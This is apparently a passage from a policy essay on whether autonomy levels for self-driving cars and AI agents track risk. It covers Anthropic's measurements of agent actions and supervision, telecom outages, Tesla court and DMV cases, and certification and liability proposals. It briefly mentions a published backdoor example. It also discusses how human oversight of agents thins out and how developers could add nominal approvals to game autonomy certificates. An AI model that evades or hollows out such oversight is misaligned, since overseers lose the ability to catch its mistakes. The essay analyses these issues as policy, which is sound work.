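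These examples can't show how strongly autonomy and risk are correlated, because Anthropic chose them for scoring high on one or the other. Anthropic reports that few groups of actions scored high on both, but it doesn't give a correlation for the full set.

Groups high in both risk and autonomy could be rare because people give agents less autonomy when the work is dangerous. But they could also be rare by chance. If 10% of groups were high in risk and 20% were high in autonomy, and the two were unrelated, only 2% would be high in both.

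Most of the actions were low-risk. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample. People were involved in 67% of actions for difficult goals, compared with 87% for the simplest ones. If difficult work is also more dangerous, people may supervise dangerous actions less often than safe ones.

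There are several reasons not to treat the risk scores as measurements of harm:

- *No incidents.* Claude estimated what could go wrong, and nobody checked how often it did.
- *Limited context.* Anthropic couldn't always tell a real financial trade from a simulated one, or see whether a person reviewed the work later. Claude also sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.
- *Averages.* If nine in ten actions in a group score 1 and the tenth scores 10, the average is only 1.9. A group can look harmless even though some of its actions are very dangerous.
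- *The mix of work.* Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result before using it. Agents in medicine or finance might show a different pattern.

Anthropic recommends using the scores to compare actions, not as precise values. It sells the models it studied, so it has an interest in a reassuring result, but it did publish the backdoor example and the limits of its method.

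Even so, this may be the most useful design so far for testing whether autonomy tracks risk. It scores autonomy and risk separately, and its count of actions gives researchers a measure of exposure. If Anthropic or another company linked such records to confirmed incidents, researchers could compare incident rates at high and low autonomy for the same kind of work.

### Grading a system after it has failed

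Counting published incidents by autonomy level would be a poor substitute for such records, because the person who assigns each level already knows what happened.

Honest assessors could reasonably disagree about the autonomy level of many incidents. One who believes that autonomy is dangerous could describe the wiped email account as an agent destroying its owner's property unasked and give it a high level, while another who noticed the two confirmations could give it a low one.

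A small bias in how assessors reclassify agents after incidents can make higher autonomy levels look riskier. Suppose there are 100 agents at Level 2 and 100 at Level 4, and ten in each group cause an incident. An assessor reads the reports and moves four of the Level 2 incidents up to Level 4, because those agents seem to have had more freedom than first thought. The record now shows six incidents at Level 2 and 14 at Level 4, so Level 4 looks more than twice as dangerous, though the original rates were equal. Nobody rereads the files of the 180 agents that caused no incidents, so no corrections among them offset the error.

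The dispute over Schott's review shows how much knowing the outcome can affect people's judgment of a decision. The review lists ten mistakes, attributes them to "a lack of care about a critical service", and calls it "astounding" that engineers could dismiss alerts because of the upgrade. Surfing Complexity replies that alerts during maintenance are often ambiguous, and that each decision must have made sense to someone at the time. Three people had approved the flawed procedure, and the engineer carried it out as written. A "low risk" label on a firewall might have looked ordinary the day before two people died, even though it looks absurd now.

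The criticism is mostly persuasive. A list of errors doesn't explain why competent people made them, and an autonomy level assigned in the same way wouldn't either. But the claim that none of the ten mistakes involved a failure to follow the process is slightly too strong, since one of them was that engineers had missed meetings meant to assess the work's impact.

Early accounts can be wrong about the facts too. Two days after the outage, Optus's chief executive said its monitoring had shown nothing abnormal after the change, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. Schott later found that alerts had gone off and call failures had been rising. Anyone classifying the incident from the first news reports would have missed both. The case is still developing. The Australian regulator has begun court proceedings, and a Senate inquiry has called on the government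 to consider taking over the emergency call service, as The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* reports.

This problem affects the driving levels less because the manufacturer assigns them before any crash. Agent developers could likewise record a system's level when they deploy it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* proposes grading agents from their code, which would work here because the code exists before any incident. For older cases, assessors could grade descriptions of both failed and uneventful runs, with the endings removed so that they wouldn't know which runs had failed.

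### Do faults spread further at higher levels?

People who see higher levels as more dangerous can reasonably reply that even if autonomy doesn't make mistakes more likely, it may let them spread before anyone can step in.

This is plausible for AI agents, and the time between checks is growing for some users. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The typical stretch was about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. An agent that acts every five seconds would take nine actions in the typical stretch and 540 in 45 minutes, and the later ones could build on a mistake in the first.

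Experienced users let Claude Code run without approvals in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, although experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. An interruption prevents further damage but doesn't undo what the agent has already done, so it works best when the actions are reversible.

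The network outages support the reply less than they seem to. Rogers's fault spread through the core in minutes after a person made the change by hand. AT&T's did the same. Once these faults had started, no supervisor could realistically have understood and stopped them in two or three minutes. At Optus there were nearly 14 hours in which to step in, but the right people didn't know that anything was wrong. Total harm depended on more than the speed of the fault:

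total harm = harm before anyone notices + harm during diagnosis and repair + harm during recovery

Automation can raise the first term by acting faster than people can follow, or lower it by detecting failures sooner. It may also shorten a repair by reversing a bad change, though Xona Partners says it is unclear whether automatic reversal would have helped with the Rogers routers that started the flood.

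Human checks were most valuable before the change, when there was still time to think. But these checks also failed: three Nokia engineers reviewed the Optus procedure, and none noticed that it lacked a step to divert traffic. If each had an independent 80% chance of noticing, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. But if each assumed that the others had looked carefully, the chance of all three missing it could be much closer to 20%, or higher.

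The reply is therefore strongest for an agent that takes many actions between checks and can't undo them. Lowering its autonomy level would probably limit the damage, if the person approving its actions has the authority and the time to judge them. The reply is weaker for a fault that spreads through machines by itself once triggered. An overload limit on Rogers's core routers would have stopped the flood whether a person or a program had deleted the filter.

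## What happens when legal duties depend on a level

Some lawmakers have written the SAE levels into statutes and permit rules without waiting for evidence that the levels track risk. Researchers have proposed similar legal uses for AI agents' autonomy levels.

Lawmakers can use an autonomy level to assign responsibility for harm, decide who must report incidents, and set safety requirements. A level could work well for one of these purposes and badly for another. A level used to assign responsibility mainly has to describe correctly who was supposed to do what, while one used to set safety requirements should also reflect how much harm the system could cause.

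The main argument for using levels is that people can know their duties before anything goes wrong. A manufacturer knows a feature's level before it sells the first car, but may need tens of millions of miles of driving to learn the feature's crash rate. A level also fits in one line of a statute, and insurers and judges can look up what it means. Finally, a level marks a natural point for responsibility to pass from user to maker. Once a manufacturer has told drivers that they may stop watching the road, it seems unfair to blame them for not watching.

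Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for AI agents, takes British law as its model. Under UK acts of 2018 and 2024, the person in the driver's seat is generally not liable for how the car drives while it is driving itself. An insurer compensates the victim quickly and can then recover the money from the manufacturer or software developer. The victim doesn't first have to work out whether a camera, a software update or a person caused the crash.

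### Why a maker might stay at Level 2

Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that many US state laws on autonomous vehicles apply only at Level 3 and above. Under J3016, the level depends on the manufacturer's intent, so a company can avoid these laws by stating that a person must supervise. Koopman calls this the "Level 2 Loophole". The company also gains a defense if the car crashes, because the duty to supervise stays with the driver.

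That duty can become unrealistic as the feature improves. Koopman doubts that any driver will be ready to brake when a feature runs a stop sign after stopping correctly at the previous 999.

Koopman describes a robotaxi with no driving controls whose maker could claim Level 2 because someone elsewhere is supervising ten vehicles at once. Suppose each vehicle needs help 1% of the time, at unrelated moments. Whenever one needs help, there is about a 9% chance that at least one of the other nine does too. The company could say that every vehicle had a supervisor, even though some would have nobody able to help them in time.

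Many features are Level 2 simply because they need supervision. A law that pushed their makers to call them Level 3 would be dangerous, because drivers would be told to stop watching cars that can't drive safely on their own. Intent to game the levels is also hard to prove. The best evidence is probably that a company describes the same feature one way to regulators and another way to buyers.

Tesla came close to this in 2021. In March it indicated to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the test version of its "full self-driving" feature was still Level 2, according to a Reuters report cited in The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Confesses to California DMV Self-Driving Tech is Overhyped* (2021). From May, its website advertised "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the DMV's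 *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

Koopman would close the loophole by extending the autonomous vehicle laws to Level 2 features that people could easily confuse with Level 4, and to any vehicle that someone can control remotely, whatever level its maker claims. This would cover the person supervising ten robotaxis. But companies could design their products to fall just short of "easily confused with Level 4", so the new boundary might have some of the same problems as the old one.

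Giving Level 2 its own duties might work better. Koopman recommends that Level 2 cars monitor their drivers effectively and be designed not to operate outside their intended conditions. If the law required both, a company that stayed at Level 2 would swap one set of duties for another instead of avoiding them.

### What California's permits require

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. They cover Levels 3 to 5, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then can it apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. Before leaving each testing stage, most manufacturers must complete a minimum mileage:

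| Vehicle | Test miles at each stage |
| --- | --- |
| Low-speed vehicles | 10,000 |
| Other light vehicles | 50,000 |
| Heavy trucks | 500,000 |

Whether a company needs a permit depends on the vehicle's autonomy level, but the amount of testing depends on the vehicle's speed and weight. Speed and weight roughly indicate how badly a vehicle could hurt someone, which the level doesn't measure.

Even so, the required 50,000 miles are weak evidence of safety. Human drivers in the areas where Teoh and colleagues studied Waymo had about four police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car would average 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles, and even a car that crashed three times as often would have about a 55% chance of finishing the stage without a crash. In the first stage, the safety driver would also prevent some crashes, making a clean record even less informative. Sidley, a law firm,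 says California will be the only state to require a specific number of test miles, and quotes research suggesting that demonstrating safety could take hundreds of millions of miles.

The rules also require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. A safety case is probably more useful than the mileage, because it can cover a specific danger, such as a child behind a school bus, that might never come up in 50,000 miles.

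Some of the other requirements fit Levels 3 to 5 well. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several:

- Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- They must direct their vehicles to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message.
- Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its vehicles commits a moving violation.

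These duties replace something a driver would otherwise do. A firefighter can ask a driver to move, and a police officer can give a driver a ticket, but neither can do this with an empty car. A level is a sensible way to decide who should have these duties, because the need for them depends on whether a person is driving. It is much less helpful for deciding how much testing a vehicle needs.

California also sets different requirements for remote staff depending on their role. Remote drivers, who do the driving task themselves, need a dedicated permit. Remote assistants, who help in other ways, need training and an ordinary driver's license. J3016 makes a similar distinction between steering a stuck car with a joystick and sending it instructions.

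A federal bill could override parts of this system. As of May 2026, the proposed SELF-DRIVE Act would stop states from restricting an automated driving system if its manufacturer had developed a safety case. Much would then depend on whether anyone checked the safety case carefully.

### What makers may call a Level 2 feature

California also has a law specifically for "Level 2 partial driving automation," as the April 2021 edition of J3016 defines it. Under *Vehicle Code section 24011.5*, sellers must give buyers a notice that names the feature and clearly describes what it can and can't do. Manufacturers and dealers may not name or market the feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous.

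This is one of the best legal uses of a level. The manufacturer still chooses the level, but if it chooses Level 2, it has to sell the feature as Level 2. The rule would make sense even if Level 2 were the safest level, because it concerns what drivers believe they have to do. Under the statute, compliance doesn't limit a company's civil liability, so a manufacturer can't avoid a lawsuit just by providing the notice.

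The DMV's case against Tesla dealt with the same problem. In December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and said it would suspend the dealer license for 30 days unless Tesla changed how it used "Autopilot" within 60 days.

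California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla stopped using the term "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept its license. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". Tesla North's *Tesla Sues California DMV to Overturn “False Advertising” Ruling on Autopilot* (2026) reports that Tesla also sued in February 2026 to reverse the false advertising ruling.

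The case shows that a regulator can act against a misleading name without crash-rate data. But the decision came about four and a half years after the marketing began, and Tesla could use the names for much of that time.

### A jury divides the blame

The most important test of the Level 2 driver's duty so far is a lawsuit over an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts.

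George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited itself to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He then dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked SUV, which struck two pedestrians. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

Both sides agreed that Autopilot was Level 2 and that McGee had not done a Level 2 driver's job. McGee admitted knowing before the crash that noticing a stop sign was the driver's job. Tesla argued that, under SAE guidance, only the driver of a Level 2 car decides when and where to use a feature. If nothing else mattered, the level would determine who was responsible.

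Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial, because a crash can have more than one legal cause. There was enough evidence for a jury to find that Autopilot's design was one of them:

- *Roads.* The owner's manual said that Autopilot's steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers use it elsewhere. The plaintiffs pointed out that General Motors already blocked Super Cruise outside its intended roads.
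- *Driver monitoring.* In three months, McGee had 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. McGee often got around them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again.
- *Warnings.* The car detected the stop sign, the parked SUV and a pedestrian, but didn't warn McGee about them. Tesla replied that its emergency systems were designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one.

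In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending.

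The jury gave the driver twice as much of the blame as Tesla, which is consistent with the Level 2 division of roles, but it rejected the idea that assigning a job to the driver ends the manufacturer's responsibility. That conclusion is close to Canellas and Haga's argument about foreseeable inattention.

The Chamber objects that the verdict would create a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. This worry is reasonable because a jury that has just heard about a death may find almost any missing safeguard negligent. The objection is less convincing for the restriction on roads if a competitor had already shown that the restriction was practical.

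The size of the award is weak evidence of how much responsibility the maker of a Level 2 system should bear, because more than 80% of it was punitive. The trial also included suggestions that Tesla had deleted crash data and evidence that it had overstated what Autopilot could do.

The result also depended on who was hurt, because in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected no damages. According to Marquette, most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers.

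An earlier case over the same product ended differently. The plaintiffs blamed Autopilot for a sudden swerve, Tesla said someone in the car must have turned the wheel, and the jury cleared Tesla (Fortune, 2023). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* adds that the driver had been drinking.

Both cases involved Level 2, but the juries had to decide different questions about what went wrong. A level is therefore a good starting point for assigning responsibility because it identifies who was supposed to be watching, but a court still has to decide whether the design made that job easier or harder.

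### Laws that ask whether anyone has to watch

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats the person's role and the vehicle's safety separately. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares the Act with UN, EU and German rules.

Under the Act, a vehicle drives "autonomously" if its equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. In practice this covers Levels 3 to 5. A separate test is whether the vehicle drives to an "acceptably safe standard". The government must write principles for that standard that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. Vehicles need authorization before they go on British roads, so a manufacturer can't shift responsibility away from the driver just by declaring Level 3.

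This is a better design than a rule based on the level alone, but it doesn't fully solve the Level 2 problem. A manufacturer that says a person must monitor the car would seem to stay outside the definition, however capable the car is. When Nolte and colleagues and Interface wrote about the Act in early 2025, its detailed rules did not exist yet and no self-driving vehicles were in use under it.

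UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers Level 4. Both require systems to be free of "unreasonable" risk, meaning more risk than a competent and careful human driver would pose. Nolte and colleagues found that neither regulation defines "risk" or "safety". They consider the technical meaning clear enough from context, but it remains uncertain which harms count, for example whether blocking traffic does.

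The UN rule also doesn't require the comparison with human drivers to match the system's operating conditions. This could matter a lot for a system that works only on motorways, where human drivers crash much less often than elsewhere.

German law has a more serious problem, because its implementing rules contain several standards that conflict. Suppose that average drivers in a town crash four times per million miles, careful drivers crash twice, and an automated car crashes three times. If all the crashes are equally severe, the car's legal position depends on which standard applies:

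| Standard | Where it appears | Does the car pass? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least as safe as a careful and competent driver | UK, UN and EU rules | No |
| No significant danger beyond the usual risk of local traffic | German rule on operating areas | Yes |
| Safer than human-driven vehicles | German rule on test cases | Yes |
| No danger to life and limb | German rule on operation | No |

No car could meet the last standard if courts took it literally. Another German rule requires a company to immediately remove a vehicle from traffic if its minimal-risk state creates a hazard, although every such state involves some risk.

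Nolte and colleagues also found that the German rules refer to the wrong technical standard. The rules require a special safety evaluation for a vehicle that allows less than a three-second margin before a possible collision at an intersection, and they accept ISO 26262 for that evaluation. But ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and a car can misjudge a gap even when all its parts are working.

A level can show which of these rulebooks applies, but it can't determine how safe a system needs to be. The German rules cover Levels 3 and 4 but don't set a consistent standard for four cars at the same level.

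### Who has to report

Companies need to know before an incident whether they will have to report it, so that they can collect the data. Basing the duty on a level works reasonably well for this. NHTSA's crash reporting order does so, but this makes Level 2 and ADS records difficult to compare.

California's new rules require companies to report mileage, system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck, but only for features at Level 3 or above. A company that keeps a feature at Level 2 therefore avoids reporting the mileage that could show whether the feature is safe. This leaves regulators without evidence that would help them decide whether Level 2 needs stricter rules.

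A better rule would require the same reports at every level, with the level recorded in each one. Smaller companies might find this expensive, but most of the benefit would come from two figures, the number of serious crashes and the miles driven with the feature on.

Telecom outage reporting already works without autonomy levels. The FCC's threshold for reporting a mobile outage depends on how long the outage lasts and how many people it could affect, so the same threshold applies to highly automated and manual networks.

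This difference in legal duties may help explain why telecom operators have reason to overstate their levels and carmakers have reason to understate theirs. Qian Bing of China Telecom worried that operators would inflate their grades, which bring prestige and no obvious new legal duties. A carmaker that moves from Level 2 to Level 3 can have to get permits, file reports and take on more liability, which gives it a reason to report the lower level to regulators.

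### Certificates for AI agents

Feng and colleagues propose a way to stop developers from simply choosing their own level. An independent body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would issue "autonomy certificates" for AI agents:

1. The developer gives the body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher.
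2. The body runs its own private tests.
3. If the results support the case, it issues a certificate stating the agent's maximum level with a particular model, set of tools and operating environment.
4. If the developer changes any of these, it has to renew the certificate, although small changes could go through a faster review.

Other developers could read the certificate before connecting their own agents to the certified one. Evaluators could also use it to decide what to test. At Levels 2 and 3, they might focus on whether the agent asks for help at the right time, and at Levels 4 and 5, on long-term planning.

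An outside check is a clear improvement on the driving levels, where the manufacturer's intent determines the level. But agents change much more often than cars. If a developer updated an agent's tools every two weeks, the agent would need 26 renewals a year, and the certifying body would either fall behind or start approving them with little scrutiny. Commercial certifiers might also compete for customers by being lenient.

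Users also learn little from a maximum level when an agent has several settings. Claude Code can run at any level from 1 to 4, depending on how the user sets it up. A Level 4 certificate would be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether a particular company had turned off approvals.

The bigger problem is that an autonomy certificate doesn't show that an agent is safe. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that needs one simple approval can be about as risky as one that needs none. If the law placed heavier duties on Level 5, a developer could exploit an AI version of the Level 2 loophole by adding an "approve" button to get a Level 4 certificate, while leaving the agent's behavior almost unchanged.

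### Moving liability from users to developers

Interface proposes using five levels of agent autonomy to help courts divide liability:

| Agent level | Who would mainly be liable |
| --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | The user, who closely oversees narrow tasks |
| 3 and 4 | Responsibility begins to move to developers |
| 5 | Developers bear more, because users have little control |

Elsewhere the brief groups Level 3 with the levels at which the user is still in charge. The difference matters because Level 3 is where a user and a developer would be most likely to disagree about who had control.

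The levels reflect an agent's range of tasks and its access to outside tools, as well as who makes the decisions. They should therefore track risk somewhat better than a scale based only on the user's role. But a court that placed an agent at Level 4 would still have to find out whether the reason was broad access, little supervision or both.

For most agents, Interface would keep the ordinary negligence standard, which makes people liable if they fail to take reasonable care. It suggests that strict liability, which applies even to someone who was careful, might be appropriate at Level 5 and perhaps for some Level 4 agents. It argues that open-ended access and limited oversight could leave the risk high despite reasonable care. That is plausible for an agent with access to a company's bank account, but strict liability is much harder to justify for an unsupervised agent that can only sort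 photographs.

Interface also recognizes that if its proposal always reduced liability when users had less control, they could protect themselves by choosing the most autonomous agent available and not watching it. It therefore wants users to remain responsible for choosing and deploying an agent carefully. This is especially important because, when the brief appeared, AI agents had no equivalent of the UK's authorization system, so users had no official assurance that an agent was safe.

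Interface hopes that liability would encourage developers to add real controls, such as approval for payments. But developers might add approvals mainly to give the user formal control. Suppose an agent prepares an order for 4,000 machine parts instead of 400, and the user approves it on a screen that shows only the supplier's name. The user is formally in control, but the developer designed a check that could not reveal the mistake. As in the Tesla case, a fair division of blame would depend on the design of the supervision as well as the level.

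A sensible compromise would be to use the level as a presumption. A court could start by assuming that the developer was mainly responsible for a Level 5 agent, then shift some of the responsibility to the user if they had ignored clear warnings or given the agent access it didn't need. This would keep liability somewhat predictable without making it depend on the level alone.

### Sorting AI systems by use

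The EU's AI Act doesn't sort systems by autonomy. According to Interface, it classifies some uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, as high risk. It also has rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risks", which regulators can identify through measures such as test results or the computing power used in training.

Sorting systems by use has a clear advantage over sorting them by autonomy level when setting safety requirements, because how badly a mistake could hurt people depends partly on the use. A program that only advises recruiters would be at a low autonomy level, but it could still unfairly keep thousands of people from getting a job. An agent that posts a shop's opening hours without supervision would be at a high level but could do very little harm.

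Interface objects that sorting systems by capability ignores how much control people keep, and that sorting them by use is difficult when one system can do many jobs. The second objection is particularly strong for AI agents. An office agent might both book meeting rooms and rank job applicants, with the same model and level of autonomy.

The law could attach the duties to such an agent's permissions. A company could use the agent freely to book meeting rooms, but would have to test it, keep records and name a responsible person before giving it access to job applications. Regulators could check these permissions more easily than the developer's intent, because access leaves a record in the company's systems.
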